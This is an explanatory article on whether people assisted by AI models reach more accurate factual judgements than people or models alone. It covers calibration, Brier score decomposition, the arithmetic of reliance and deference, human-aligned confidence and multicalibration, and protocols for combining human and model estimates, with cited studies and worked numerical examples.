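# Can AI-assisted truth-seeking outperform human reasoning, and what calibration would it need?

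## What is compared, how confidence is scored, and the arithmetic of relying on a model

AI-assisted truth-seeking means using an AI model to settle a question of fact: whether a claim is true, what the answer to a problem is, or how likely an event is. The model is now usually a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of text to produce text in reply to a request. The user gets an answer, often with an indication of confidence such as a percentage or the word "probably", and must decide what to do with it. Researchers studied this kind of decision long before language models existed. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) cites work on reliance from the early 1990s onward, much of it about how much advice one person, the "judge", takes from another, the "advisor".

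Deferring to a model means adopting its answer as one's own. Users over-rely on the model when they defer to a wrong answer, and under-rely on it when they reject a right one. Most people do both. Whether they end up more accurate than they would have been alone depends on how often they make each error and on how accurate they and the model were to begin with.

### Three comparisons

Three comparisons are easy to confuse: the model alone against people alone, people with the model against people without it, and people with the model against the model alone. A favourable result in one does not imply a favourable result in the others.

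*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes augmentation, where people with an AI system do better than people alone, from synergy, where they do better than both people alone and the system alone. Augmentation is the relevant standard when the user would otherwise reason unaided, or when law or ethics requires a person to decide. If the user could simply copy the model's answer, the relevant standard is synergy.

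Vaccaro and her co-authors describe an experiment that shows how much the comparisons can differ. People from one pool did several tasks through the same interface, each time with an AI system of the same accuracy. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the system alone got 73% right, people alone 55%, and people with the system 69%. People gained 14 points from using the system, but would have gained four more by accepting all its answers. In classifying pictures of birds, the system again got 73%, but people alone got 81% and people with the system got 90%, better than either alone. Across the 106 experiments in their meta-analysis, the average result resembled the hotel reviews, with augmentation but no synergy.

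### Which people

All of these comparisons need a human baseline, and the choice of people to measure can reverse the result. *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts* (Akben, Gude and Ajjan, 2025) used a test in which one looks at a photograph of a person's eyes and picks the mental state from four options. OpenAI's GPT-4o, run in February 2025, got 90% right, against an average of 71% for 17,680 people. But when groups of 5 to 90 members chose the option with the most votes, groups of people did better than equally large groups of GPT-4o runs. Voting helps when members make different mistakes, because the wrong answers split the vote and the right one can win. Repeated runs of one model tend to give the same answers, including the same mistakes, so they gain much less from voting.

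"Humans" can mean either the average person or a pooled group. In *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), 407 volunteers tried visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. Participants solved 66% of the test items they attempted. Yet each puzzle in the final set was solved by at least two people, so "humans" can also be said to solve 100% of them. That figure is so high partly because the designers dropped puzzles that fewer than two people could solve. It shows that the puzzles are solvable, but it is a poor estimate of what one person would score on the whole set.

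"Expert" is also loosely defined. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems plan research experiments, has at least two experienced researchers attempt each task and uses the best attempt as its expert baseline, which is harder to beat than an average expert's attempt. In forecasting, the usual reference is the superforecaster, a person with a long record of unusually accurate probability forecasts. But *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that "superforecaster level" in recent studies means the pooled forecast of several experts. The human figures in *ForecastBench* (2024), a standing test of forecasting models, are likewise group medians. On its error measure, where lower is better, the median forecast of the public scored 0.096 and that of the superforecasters 0.076. A model scoring 0.085 would beat the public median but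 not the superforecaster median, and neither result would show how it compares with a single member of the public. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) reports that a crowd's advantage over a randomly chosen forecaster is often modest when the crowd's forecast is a simple mean or median.

In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) propose replacing single reference points such as "average person" with scales that refer to the whole world's population. They argue that most baselines use whoever was easy to recruit, often students or online workers, so a claim of "human level" depends on the sample as much as on the model. Nobody has tested the whole world's population, so they use a language model to extrapolate to it from existing samples. A less ambitious remedy is to specify who the people are and test them under fair conditions. *Measuring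 Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposal from Google, distinguishes a system that beats the median of a human sample from one that reaches its 99th percentile, and recommends giving the people the same tools as the system. Equal tools matter a good deal for questions of fact, where a model with a search engine may otherwise be compared with people working from memory.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

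A user cannot tell from an accuracy figure which of a model's answers to trust. For that, the model's stated confidence has to be informative, which depends on two properties. A source is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the claims to which it gives 80% confidence are true. It has discrimination if its confidence is higher when it is right than when it is wrong. A source can easily have one property without the other. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, describe a model that reports 70% confidence every time and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. They also warn that the confidence a model puts into words, which is all that users see, can be poorly calibrated even when its internal probabilities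 are well calibrated, or the reverse.

In a hypothetical example, three sources each estimate the probability that each of ten claims is true, and five of the claims are true. Source A gives all ten claims 50%. Source B gives 80% to five claims, of which four are true, and 20% to the other five, of which one is true. Source C divides the claims into the same two groups as B but gives them 99% and 1%.

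The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower is better. Source A misses by 0.5 on every claim and scores 0.25, as anyone would by always answering 50%. Source B misses by 0.2 on eight claims and by 0.8 on two, so it scores (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16. Source C misses by 0.01 on eight claims and by 0.99 on two, so it scores about 0.196. Compared with B, C's near-certainty lowers its score by about 0.03 on the eight claims it judges correctly and raises it by about 0.07 on the two it misjudges.

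That is no accident of the numbers. Suppose a source gives the probability p to a group of claims of which a share q is true. Its average squared miss on the group is q(1−p)² + (1−q)p², and this rearranges to

(p−q)² + q(1−q).

The source controls only the term (p−q)², which is zero when p equals q. So nobody can expect to improve a Brier score by exaggerating. Statisticians call a score with this property "proper".

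The same expression leads to a decomposition that Allan Murphy published in 1973. Average (p−q)² over all the groups and the result is the source's calibration error. The other term, q(1−q), is the variation that remains inside each group. As *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) sets out, the average of that leftover variation equals the total variation in the outcomes minus the part that the grouping accounts for. Hence

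Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty.

Discrimination here is the average squared distance between each group's share of true claims and the overall share. Uncertainty is the overall share of true claims multiplied by the share of false ones, in this case 0.5 × 0.5.

| Source | Probabilities given | Calibration error | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
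| A | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B | 80% and 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| C | 99% and 1% | 0.036 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.196 |

*Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) credits Siegert with a practical way to read the table. Someone who knows C's record can turn C into B by reading every 99% as 80% and every 1% as 20%. The improvement, 0.036, is C's calibration error. Relabelling cannot improve A in this way, because A gives the same number to true and false claims. Overconfidence can therefore be corrected if someone has kept a record on similar questions, but a lack of discrimination cannot.

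The uncertainty term depends on the questions, not on the source of the forecasts, so Brier scores from different sets of questions are not comparable. If one event in twenty happens, a forecaster who always answers 5% scores 0.0475, far better than B, despite having no discrimination. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) therefore treats the uncertainty term as the score a useful forecast has to get below.

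*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes that Murphy's discrimination term doesn't depend on direction, that is, on whether the higher probabilities go to the true claims or the false ones. If B's numbers are reversed, so that the mostly true group gets 20% and the mostly false group 80%, discrimination stays at 0.09. Calibration error becomes 0.36, which accounts for the whole increase in the Brier score, to 0.52. Many studies of language models instead measure discrimination with the AUROC, which does depend on direction. For the ten claims, the AUROC is the chance that a randomly drawn true claim has a higher probability than a randomly drawn false one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for A, 0.8 for both B and C, and 0.2 for B reversed.

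Suppose B gives the user verdicts instead of probabilities, calling a claim "true" when its probability is above 50% and "false" when it is below. Eight of its ten verdicts are right, and its confidence in each of the ten is 80%. B is still calibrated and still scores 0.16. It separates true claims from false ones quite well, but its confidence doesn't distinguish its right verdicts from its wrong ones at all. A user who has time to double-check two of the ten verdicts therefore gets no help from B in choosing them.

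The most common summary of calibration alone is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Answers are sorted into bins by stated confidence, and the ECE is the average gap between a bin's mean confidence and its share of right answers, weighted by bin size. In the table, the ECE is 0 for A, 0 for B and 0.19 for C. Its main weakness is that a source can get an ECE of zero by always reporting the overall rate, as A does. The result also depends on the bins. If all ten of C's claims go into a single bin, average confidence and share true are both 50%, so C's ECE falls to 0. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) adds that uniformly high confidence looks good whenever accuracy is high. A model that is right 97% of the time and always reports 99% has an ECE of 0.02, but its confidence is no lower on the answers it gets wrong. A low ECE is therefore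 worth little without a measure of discrimination.

### The arithmetic of relying on a model

A score for the model's confidence leaves open what users do with the model's answers. Suppose that the model is right with probability a. Let r1 be the probability that the user ends up right when the model is right, and r0 the probability that the user ends up right when the model is wrong. Every question belongs to one case or the other, so

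assisted accuracy = a·r1 + (1−a)·r0.

This is an identity, true of any model and any user, and it assumes nothing about psychology. Assisted users beat the model when a·r1 + (1−a)·r0 is greater than a, which is to say when

(1−a)·r0 > a·(1−r1).

The left side is the share of all questions on which the user corrects a model error. The right side is the share on which the user changes a right answer to a wrong one. Users do better than the model only if the first share is larger.

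Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and users would answer 60 correctly on their own. With the model's help, users are right on 90% of the questions it gets right and 20% of those it gets wrong. They keep 72 of its 80 right answers and correct 4 of its 20 errors, so they get 76 right. This is augmentation, because they get 16 more right than they would alone, but not synergy, because they get 4 fewer right than the model. To match the model while still keeping 72 of its right answers, they would have to correct 8 of its errors.

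As the model improves, augmentation gets easier, but the requirement for synergy gets harder to meet. If a rises to 0.95 and users' habits stay the same, their accuracy improves to 0.865, but they now trail the model by 8.5 points. Even if they caught every error the model made, they would still trail it, because they would gain 5 points and lose 9.5.

How well people do with a model depends on how much more often they follow it when it is right than when it is wrong, not just on how often they follow it overall. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a model that is right two times in three and users who follow it two times in three. They get every answer right if they override it only when it is wrong, but only one in three if they override it only when it is right. In practice, the difference between the two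 rates can be small. In one condition of *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) collects studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI system's diagnosis, and then gave a final one. The values below for the terms in the identity come from the paper's counts for two of these studies, one on heart tracings and one on the severity of ulcerative colitis.

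| Case | a | r1 | r0 | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Unaided accuracy | Assisted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 4.0% | 8.0% | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Heart tracings | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 8.6% | 12.1% | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 12.6% | 8.3% | 0.83 | 0.84 |

The colitis study has the same a and r1 as the worked example, to two decimals, but its r0 differs enough to produce synergy, where the worked example fell short of the system alone. The margin over the clinicians' unaided score is narrow.

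The low r0 in the heart study was mostly due to clinicians' own wrong first answers, not gullibility. The system was wrong 252 times, and on 169 of those occasions the clinician's first answer had been wrong too. Of the 83 right first answers, the clinicians gave up only 12. In all 102 cases where the system was right and the clinician's final answer was wrong, the clinician had started out wrong and not taken the advice. *Explain To Decide* (2023) points out that counting how often people follow right advice doesn't show whether it influenced them, since they may have agreed with it anyway. Recording the first answer solves this problem and allows two measures to be computed. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the person switched to the right answer. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a right first answer and wrong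 advice in which the person kept their answer. By Campagner's counts, these were 41% and 86% for the heart tracings, and 34% and 78% for colitis. The colitis clinicians, who achieved synergy, therefore handled advice slightly worse on both measures. But they knew more to begin with, particularly where the system failed: they had been right unaided on 635 of its 869 errors.

Augmentation can fail as well, and overall accuracy may hide a large drop in accuracy on the questions the model gets wrong. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) had committees of three raters judge 3,957 questions with and without help. In one condition, raters saw three candidate answers from Anthropic's model Sonnet. Where Sonnet on its own was right, the committees' accuracy rose by 7.3 points, and where it was wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Sonnet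 was right on 65.3% of the questions, so the gain added about 4.8 points to overall accuracy and the loss removed about 5.6, lowering it from 62.5% to 61.7%. With help from Google's Gemini, accuracy fell almost as far where the model was wrong, from 36.2% to 21.8%, but it rose by 11.5 points where the model was right, and overall accuracy increased to 64.5%. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational and do not isolate the effect of the help.

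For a model of given accuracy, stated confidence can make a difference only by changing r1 or r0. It has to lead users to keep more of the right answers or doubt more of the wrong ones. A model that states 80% confidence in every answer gives users no basis for choosing which to keep and which to doubt.

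## Theory: what a model's confidence must satisfy for deference to help

Suppose an editor must decide which claims to publish, and all she knows about each one is the probability a model gives that it is true. She gains 3 points for publishing a true claim, loses 7 for publishing a false one, and scores zero for a claim she holds back. Publishing a claim that has probability p of being true earns her 3p − 7(1−p) points on average, which is more than zero when p exceeds 0.7. If the model is calibrated, she should publish the claims to which it gives 80% and hold back those to which it gives 60%. No other policy scores higher on average, because the model's probability is the only information she has about each claim.

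Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, state that when a yes-or-no decision depends only on a calibrated confidence, the best policy is to use a single cutoff. The cutoff is the loss from publishing a false claim divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from publishing a true one, here 7/(7+3), or 70%. Calibration makes this policy safe but doesn't guarantee a gain. Source A in the earlier example is calibrated but gives 50% to every claim, so an editor who follows it publishes nothing and gains nothing. With source B, she publishes the five claims rated 80%, of which four are true, and gains 5 points.

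### Older results on when to defer

I. J. Good argued in 1967 that free evidence cannot be expected to make a decision worse. *Evidence* describes this idea as a platitude: evidence makes beliefs more accurate and decisions wiser. If we sort the possible cases by what the evidence turns out to be, then within each group, the option that looks best given the evidence has an expected payoff at least as high as the option the person would have chosen without looking. Because that is true of every group, it is true on average. The argument assumes that the evidence is free, that looking at it doesn't change the outcome, and that the person interprets it correctly. The last assumption is the hard one to meet when the evidence is somebody else's opinion.

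In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) ask when a person should be willing to hand every decision to an expert. Each option is then judged by the expert's probabilities and the person's own payoffs. It is sufficient that the person follows a principle philosophers call Reflection, which requires them to adopt the expert's probability for a claim on learning it. For example, if they learn that the expert's probability is 80%, theirs becomes 80% too. Good's argument then applies directly, because within each group of cases the option that is best by the expert's probabilities is also best by the person's own.

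Reflection is too strong for some experts, though. An expert may be unsure that its own probabilities are the ones to follow. Someone who learns those probabilities then knows something the expert is unsure of, and can't consistently adopt them unchanged. Dorst and colleagues therefore propose a weaker condition, Total Trust. It requires that, for any quantity and any number t, a person who learns that the expert's estimate is at least t must also have an estimate of at least t. They prove that Total Trust holds exactly when the person would rather base any decision on the expert's probabilities than on their own. It also holds exactly when the person expects the expert's estimates to be more accurate than their own on every reasonable measure.

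When the payoffs depend only on whether one claim is true, Total Trust can be checked against a record of the source's probabilities and the outcomes. For every cutoff t, at least a share t of the claims given a probability of t or more must be true, and at most a share t of the claims given t or less can be true. A calibrated source always passes. Source C fails because only 80% of the claims it gives 99% are true. Suppose the editor gains 1 point for publishing a true claim and loses 9 for publishing a false one, so her cutoff is 90%. If she follows C and publishes five claims, four of them true, she loses 5 points overall, whereas she would have lost nothing by ignoring C.

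A miscalibrated source can also be worth deferring to. *Local Trust* describes a weather forecaster, Alice, who is overconfident when she says 75%, but to whom it is still worth delegating any bet on the weather. This is possible if her higher forecasts come true often enough to make up for the shortfall at 75%. However, *Local Trust* adds that someone whose best estimate after hearing her 75% is 70% does even better by using the 70% than by delegating.

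These theorems relate the expert's probabilities to the person's opinions, not to the facts. A person who wrongly believes a model is well informed will expect to gain by deferring to it, but may lose. The person's opinions also include everything they already know about the claim. A model can be calibrated over all claims and still be a poor guide to the ones this person knows something about.

### Why calibration fails once the person knows something

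Suppose that, before seeing the model's answers, the editor sorts 200 claims into 100 she is sure are true and 100 she is unsure about. In each group, the model gives 50 claims a confidence of 60% and the other 50 a confidence of 80%.

| Model's confidence | True when she is unsure | True when she is sure | True overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 of 50 (80%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 60% |
| 80% | 30 of 50 (60%) | 50 of 50 (100%) | 80% |

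Although the model is perfectly calibrated, the editor, whose cutoff is 70%, should publish a claim she is unsure about when the model gives it 60% and hold it back when the model gives it 80%. Her own confidence looks useless by itself, since 70 of the 100 claims in each of her two piles are true, and it becomes useful only when combined with the model's.

| Policy | Claims published | True | Points |
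|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | 200 | 140 | 0 |
| Publish what the model rates 80% | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Publish what the model rates 80%, if she is also sure | 50 | 50 | 150 |
| Publish the 80% claims if sure and the 60% claims if unsure | 100 | 90 | 200 |

Few people would think of the best policy, because most would assume that a claim deserves more trust when either they or the model is more confident, other things being equal. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call policies that follow this assumption monotone. If a monotone policy leads the person to publish at one pair of confidence levels, it also does so whenever either level is higher and neither is lower. They treat monotone policies as the ones a rational person would follow. In the example, the best monotone policy is to publish only when both the person and the model are confident, and it earns 150 points out of a possible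 200.

Their impossibility theorem generalises the example to infinitely many decision problems. In each, the model is perfectly calibrated and the truth rate never falls as the person's own confidence rises, yet every monotone policy earns strictly less than the best policy. The proof needs only one level of model confidence, such as the 60% row of the table, at which the truth rate is above the cutoff when the person is less confident and below it when she is more confident. A monotone policy must publish at least as readily in the "sure" cell of that row as in the "unsure" cell, but any policy that reverses the order does better.

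A more capable model doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that it can arise even when the model gives the exact probability that a claim is true, given everything the model can observe. The person's confidence also depends on things the model can't observe, so she may be more confident in one of two claims that look identical to the model.

The theorem shows that such problems exist, not that they are common. "Rational" is also a strong word for a monotone policy, because an editor who had seen the table of truth rates could reasonably publish the 60% claims she was unsure about. The result matters for people who have no such table and naturally assume that higher confidence deserves more trust.

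### Human-aligned confidence and multicalibration

Model confidence is human-aligned if the truth rate never falls when the model's confidence or the person's confidence rises. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that if this holds, some monotone policy is optimal. The example violates this condition twice. In the "unsure" column, the truth rate falls from 80% to 60% as the model's confidence rises, and in the 60% row, it falls from 80% to 40% as the editor's confidence rises.

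An approximate version of the result tolerates a fall of up to α after setting aside up to α/2 of the cases at each level of the person's confidence. Some monotone policy then loses at most α times the sum of the gain from a right "yes" and one and a half times the cost of a wrong one, per decision. For the editor that is 13.5α points. The largest fall in the example is 0.4, so the bound allows a loss of 5.4 points per claim, which is more than the 2.1 points per claim an editor would earn by publishing all the true claims and no others. The actual loss is 50 points over 200 claims, or 0.25 per claim. The guarantee is therefore informative only when misalignment is very small.

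One way to obtain alignment is multicalibration, which means calibration within each of many specified groups of cases as well as on average. Here the cases are grouped by the person's own confidence. For example, 80% of the claims the model rates at 80% must be true when she is unsure, and also when she is sure. The truth rate then depends only on the model's number, so it can't fall as her confidence or the model's rises. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez also prove an approximate version, in which multicalibration to within α/2 guarantees both alignment and ordinary calibration to within α.

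In the example, multicalibration changes the model's 60% to 80% when the editor is unsure and to 40% when she is sure. It changes the model's 80% to 60% when she is unsure and to 100% when she is sure. She can again take the number at face value. Publishing everything above 70% is her best policy and earns all 200 points.

The model must receive the person's confidence as an input before it gives its own, which is not how such systems usually work, as Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez acknowledge. It also needs a record of past cases, which one of their two methods groups by the person's confidence. The method then divides each group into equal-sized bins by the model's confidence and replaces that confidence with the share of true cases in the bin. The number of past cases required rises in proportion to the number of confidence levels and to the inverse square of the tolerated error. It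 also rises if some level of the person's confidence is rare.

The person's confidence has to stay as it was when the record was made. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) investigates whether people's self-confidence moves towards the AI's over 40 joint decisions, with and without feedback. It warns that such a drift could undermine people's reliance on both themselves and the AI. The drift would also change the groups for which the model was multicalibrated.

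Multicalibration is sufficient for alignment but not necessary. Suppose the truth rates in the 60% row were 45% and 75%, and those in the 80% row were 65% and 95%. The model would be aligned and calibrated, but not multicalibrated. The editor should then publish everything she is sure about and nothing else. That policy is monotone, but she wouldn't arrive at it by taking the model's numbers at face value, so she would have to learn how to interpret them.

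Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) work out how much alignment helps with this learning in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*. Under perfect alignment, the best policy has one cutoff on the model's confidence for each level of the person's own. Someone with four levels of confidence who uses a model with a hundred has to find four cutoffs, instead of judging 400 combinations separately. Without alignment, the total loss that no learner can avoid in the worst case grows with the square root of the product of the number of combinations and the number of decisions. With alignment, a logarithmic factor replaces the number of model levels.

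The analysis assumes that cases keep coming from the same distribution and that the person learns the truth every time, even about claims she held back. Corvelo Benz and colleagues mention traders, who see the whole market move whether or not they trade, but someone who asks a model whether a rumour is true may never learn the answer.

### Two tests with people

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez checked their theory on an existing dataset in which people judged the period of a painting, the presence of sarcasm in a text, the city in a photograph, or whether a person earned over $50,000 a year. They used 15,063 predictions from 471 American participants, who gave their confidence before and after seeing a classifier's confidence. Alignment was almost perfect for cities. The average violation of alignment was more than a hundred times larger for incomes, and paintings and sarcasm fell in between.

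People with the classifier's help separated the two answers better than people alone in all four tasks, but they did better than the classifier alone only for cities. For paintings, the AUROC was 0.727 for people alone, 0.820 for people with help and 0.867 for the classifier. For incomes, it was 0.799 for people with help and 0.800 for the classifier. As the theory assumes, the higher the classifier's confidence was, the further participants shifted theirs upwards.

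The pattern fits the theory, but there were only four tasks, and they differed in many ways besides alignment. Each task had only about 32 distinct items, spread over eight bands of classifier confidence, so one odd painting could produce a violation. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez note that they didn't vary alignment within a task, and they advise caution.

They did so in a later experiment, reported in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), in which 703 people played a card game. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and said how confident they were that a card drawn at random from the pile would be red. They then saw an AI's probability and made a final guess. The experimenters built the piles so that the AI was perfectly calibrated, and varied alignment by biasing which 21 cards players saw. In the least aligned group, the visible cards leaned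 towards red when the pile held fewer red cards than the AI's number implied, and towards black when it held more. The largest alignment violation in that group was 0.20, compared with 0.10 and 0.06 in two other groups of about 100 people.

Players whose first guess was the less likely colour switched to the likelier one more often in the two better-aligned groups than in the least aligned group, by at least 15 percentage points. Better calibration can't account for this, because the measured calibration error was lowest in the least aligned group, at 0.036 against 0.090 and 0.055 in the other two.

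The theorem may not explain the difference between the groups either. It concerns the best result a monotone policy can achieve, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez found that this ceiling hardly differed between the groups. The groups differed in how close their players came to it. One possible reason is that players in the better-aligned groups disagreed with the AI more often in cases where its advice could correct them. The groups had also seen differently biased cards, and comparing only players with equally good first guesses may not fully correct for this.

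A fourth group allows a cleaner comparison. Its cards were biased in the same way as the least aligned group's, but the experimenters had multicalibrated the AI's numbers using data from 302 other players. This reduced the largest violation from 0.20 to 0.12. Players chose the more likely colour about 2 percentage points more often than the least aligned group, both after a good first guess and after a bad one, though the evidence for the second improvement was weak. So far, the measured benefit of recalibrating the model's confidence alone is small.

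### When two sources are better than one

An editor can also combine her own estimate with the model's instead of choosing between them. Whether that helps depends on how accurate the two are and on how far their errors coincide. Suppose both estimate some quantity without systematic bias, the model with a typical error of 10 and the person with a typical error of 20. Let r be the correlation between their errors. A weighted average that puts a small weight w on the person's estimate changes the model's squared error by about

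2w(r × 10 × 20 − 10²).

This is negative, which means an improvement, when r is below 10/20. In general, giving some weight to the less accurate source helps only if the correlation is below the ratio of the smaller error to the larger. The closer the two sources are in accuracy, the higher the correlation can be before the less accurate one stops helping.

The benefit of combining the two also depends on the weights. With uncorrelated errors, the best weights are 80% for the model and 20% for the person, which reduce the typical error from 10 to about 8.9. A plain average raises it to about 11.2. Equal weights would beat the model only if the two sets of errors had a correlation below −0.25, meaning that they tend to go in opposite directions. Steyvers and colleagues (2022) derived a related condition for people and image classifiers. A combination can beat both even if their accuracy differs,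 as long as the difference stays within a limit that depends on the correlation between their confidence scores.

The same algebra works for probabilities. Giving the person some weight improves the Brier score if the product of the model's error and the person's error, averaged over all claims, is below the model's own Brier score. The weights come from past cases, so the calculation assumes that the sizes of the errors and their correlation will stay the same. The person can reason in any way, as long as she gives her estimate independently.

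Averaging can still lose much useful information. In the four-cell example, an editor whose own estimates are calibrated gives every claim a 70% chance of being true. The average product of her errors and the model's is 0.20, the same as the model's Brier score, so giving her estimate any weight would not improve the score. Using the truth rate in each of the four cells as the forecast would lower the score to 0.16. Her knowledge changes how likely a claim is to be true at a given level of model confidence, and an average can't account for that.

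### Testing whether the person knows anything more

People can reliably correct more of a model's errors than they introduce only if they have information that the model lacks. Comparing their accuracy with the model's doesn't show whether they do. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an outcome that depends on two factors. The algorithm uses the first factor precisely but has no data on the second, while the expert observes both and uses them crudely. The expert can be much less accurate overall and still have information that no algorithm could extract from the first factor.

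Their test uses pairs of cases that are identical in everything the algorithm can observe. If the expert knows nothing more than the algorithm, which case in a pair gets which judgement is random. The test repeatedly swaps the judgements within each pair at random and counts how often the shuffled judgements do as well as the real ones. If they rarely do, the expert has information the algorithm lacks.

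Alur and colleagues applied this test to 3,617 emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding, using a standard risk score computed from nine characteristics. Physicians' decisions about whether to admit each patient were right 55% of the time. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time, while missing hardly any more of the serious cases. But among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical characteristics, swapping the physicians' decisions would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in only 2. A result like this would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. The physicians knew something that the score left out, although swapping their decisions changed the number of errors in only 44 pairs.

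The test assumes that the judgement doesn't itself alter the outcome. This assumption is safer for a claim about the past than for a hospital admission. The test also needs matching pairs, but no two claims put to a language model are worded alike. Alur and colleagues note that this can be solved by using the model's prediction as the only characteristic and pairing claims to which the model gave the same probability.

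Even then, the test can miss information like that in the four-cell example. The editor is more confident in true claims than in false ones among those rated 80%, but the reverse holds among those rated 60%, so the two patterns cancel over all 200 claims. Running the test on the 80% claims alone would reveal her knowledge.

### Exchanging estimates until both agree

Conversation is another way to pool information. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two perfect reasoners who start from the same assumptions and have common knowledge of each other's probabilities for an event must hold the same probability. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces perfect reasoning with a form of calibration. The model gives a probability, the person answers with hers, the model revises, and they continue until their probabilities are within a small distance ε of each other.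 They then learn the truth and move on to the next case.

The person and the model must both be "conversation calibrated". For example, when the person says 70% at a given round just after the model has said 50%, the claim must be true in 70% of such cases. The same must hold for every other pair of numbers and for the model's replies to the person.

This is enough for disagreement to improve the estimates. By the previous section's formula for average squared error, the model's 50% has a larger error than the person's 70% by (0.7 − 0.5)², or 0.04. Every reply that differs from the last number by more than ε therefore reduces the average squared error on those cases by more than ε². The error can't go below zero, so these disagreements must eventually stop. Collina and colleagues show that the two agree within 1/(ε²δ) rounds on all but a share δ of the cases, and that their final estimates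 have a lower squared error than either's first estimate.

The bound doesn't depend on how complicated the subject is, but it is large. Reaching agreement to within 10 percentage points on 90% of cases takes at most 1,000 rounds, though real exchanges might be much shorter. In another version, the two exchange only the action each would take, such as "publish" or "hold back". This is easier for a person than giving numbers, and it lowers the bound to 1/(εδ), with ε now measured in payoff.

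The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the cases, so the mix of questions need not be stable. But the truth must be revealed after each conversation, and the guarantee applies only over a long series of conversations. Collina and colleagues provide an algorithm that makes any model conversation-calibrated. Nothing comparable exists for the person, who has to meet the condition on her own. The condition is weaker than perfect rationality, but in the four-cell example an editor could meet it only by answering the model's 80% with 60% when she is unsure, or by ignoring what she knows and repeating the model's number.

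The editor who merely repeats the model's number agrees with it at once but adds nothing. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which even perfect reasoners learn nothing from sharing their estimates. Alice and Bob each see a random bit, 0 or 1, and the claim is true if the bits differ. Each can only say 50%, so they agree immediately, although their two bits together determine the answer.

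To rule out such failures, Collina and colleagues add two conditions. First, across the cases where a party gives the same reply to the same number, that reply must be as accurate as the best rule using only that party's information. This excludes the editor who repeats the model's number. Second, whenever some rule using both parties' information beats a constant guess, some rule using only one party's information must beat it too. The two-bit example violates this condition. When both conditions hold, the conversation's final estimates are at least as accurate as the best rule in a chosen class that uses both parties' information. Collina and colleagues also prove that when perfect reasoners agree, their estimate is at least as accurate as the best linear rule, whatever the distribution. But in the four-cell example, the best linear rule repeats the model's number, so this result does not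 guarantee that the editor will improve on it.

### If the questions or the users change

Multicalibration, learned cutoffs and weighted averages all rely on new questions resembling those on record. Ordinary calibration also depends on the share of claims in each cell. In the four-cell example, the editor was sure about half of the claims at each level of model confidence. Suppose a less knowledgeable colleague is unsure about four in five, and the truth rates inside the cells stay the same. Of the claims that the model rates 60%, 72% are now true, and of those it rates 80%, only 68% are. The claims with the higher rating are now less likely to be true, though the model has not changed. Multicalibrated confidence would stay calibrated, because the truth rate in each cell is the same. It would lose its calibration if those rates changed, for instance when the questions move to a subject on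 which the model is less reliable.

All this can be checked against past cases if there are enough of them. With 50 claims in a cell and a truth rate of 60%, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points takes about 370 claims per cell.

### Requirements on the model's confidence

1. For users with no information of their own, the confidence should be calibrated on the kind of question they ask. Sort past answers by stated confidence and compare each level with the share that proved true.
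2. If it isn't calibrated, delegating can still be better than deciding blind. For every cutoff t, at least a share t of the claims rated t or higher should be true, and at most a share t of those rated t or lower.
3. The stated values should fall on both sides of the user's own cutoff. If they all fall on one side, a user who follows them makes the same decision every time.
4. For users with some knowledge, the confidence should be human-aligned. Record the user's confidence before showing the model's, tabulate the truth rate for each pair of levels, and look for any fall as either confidence rises.
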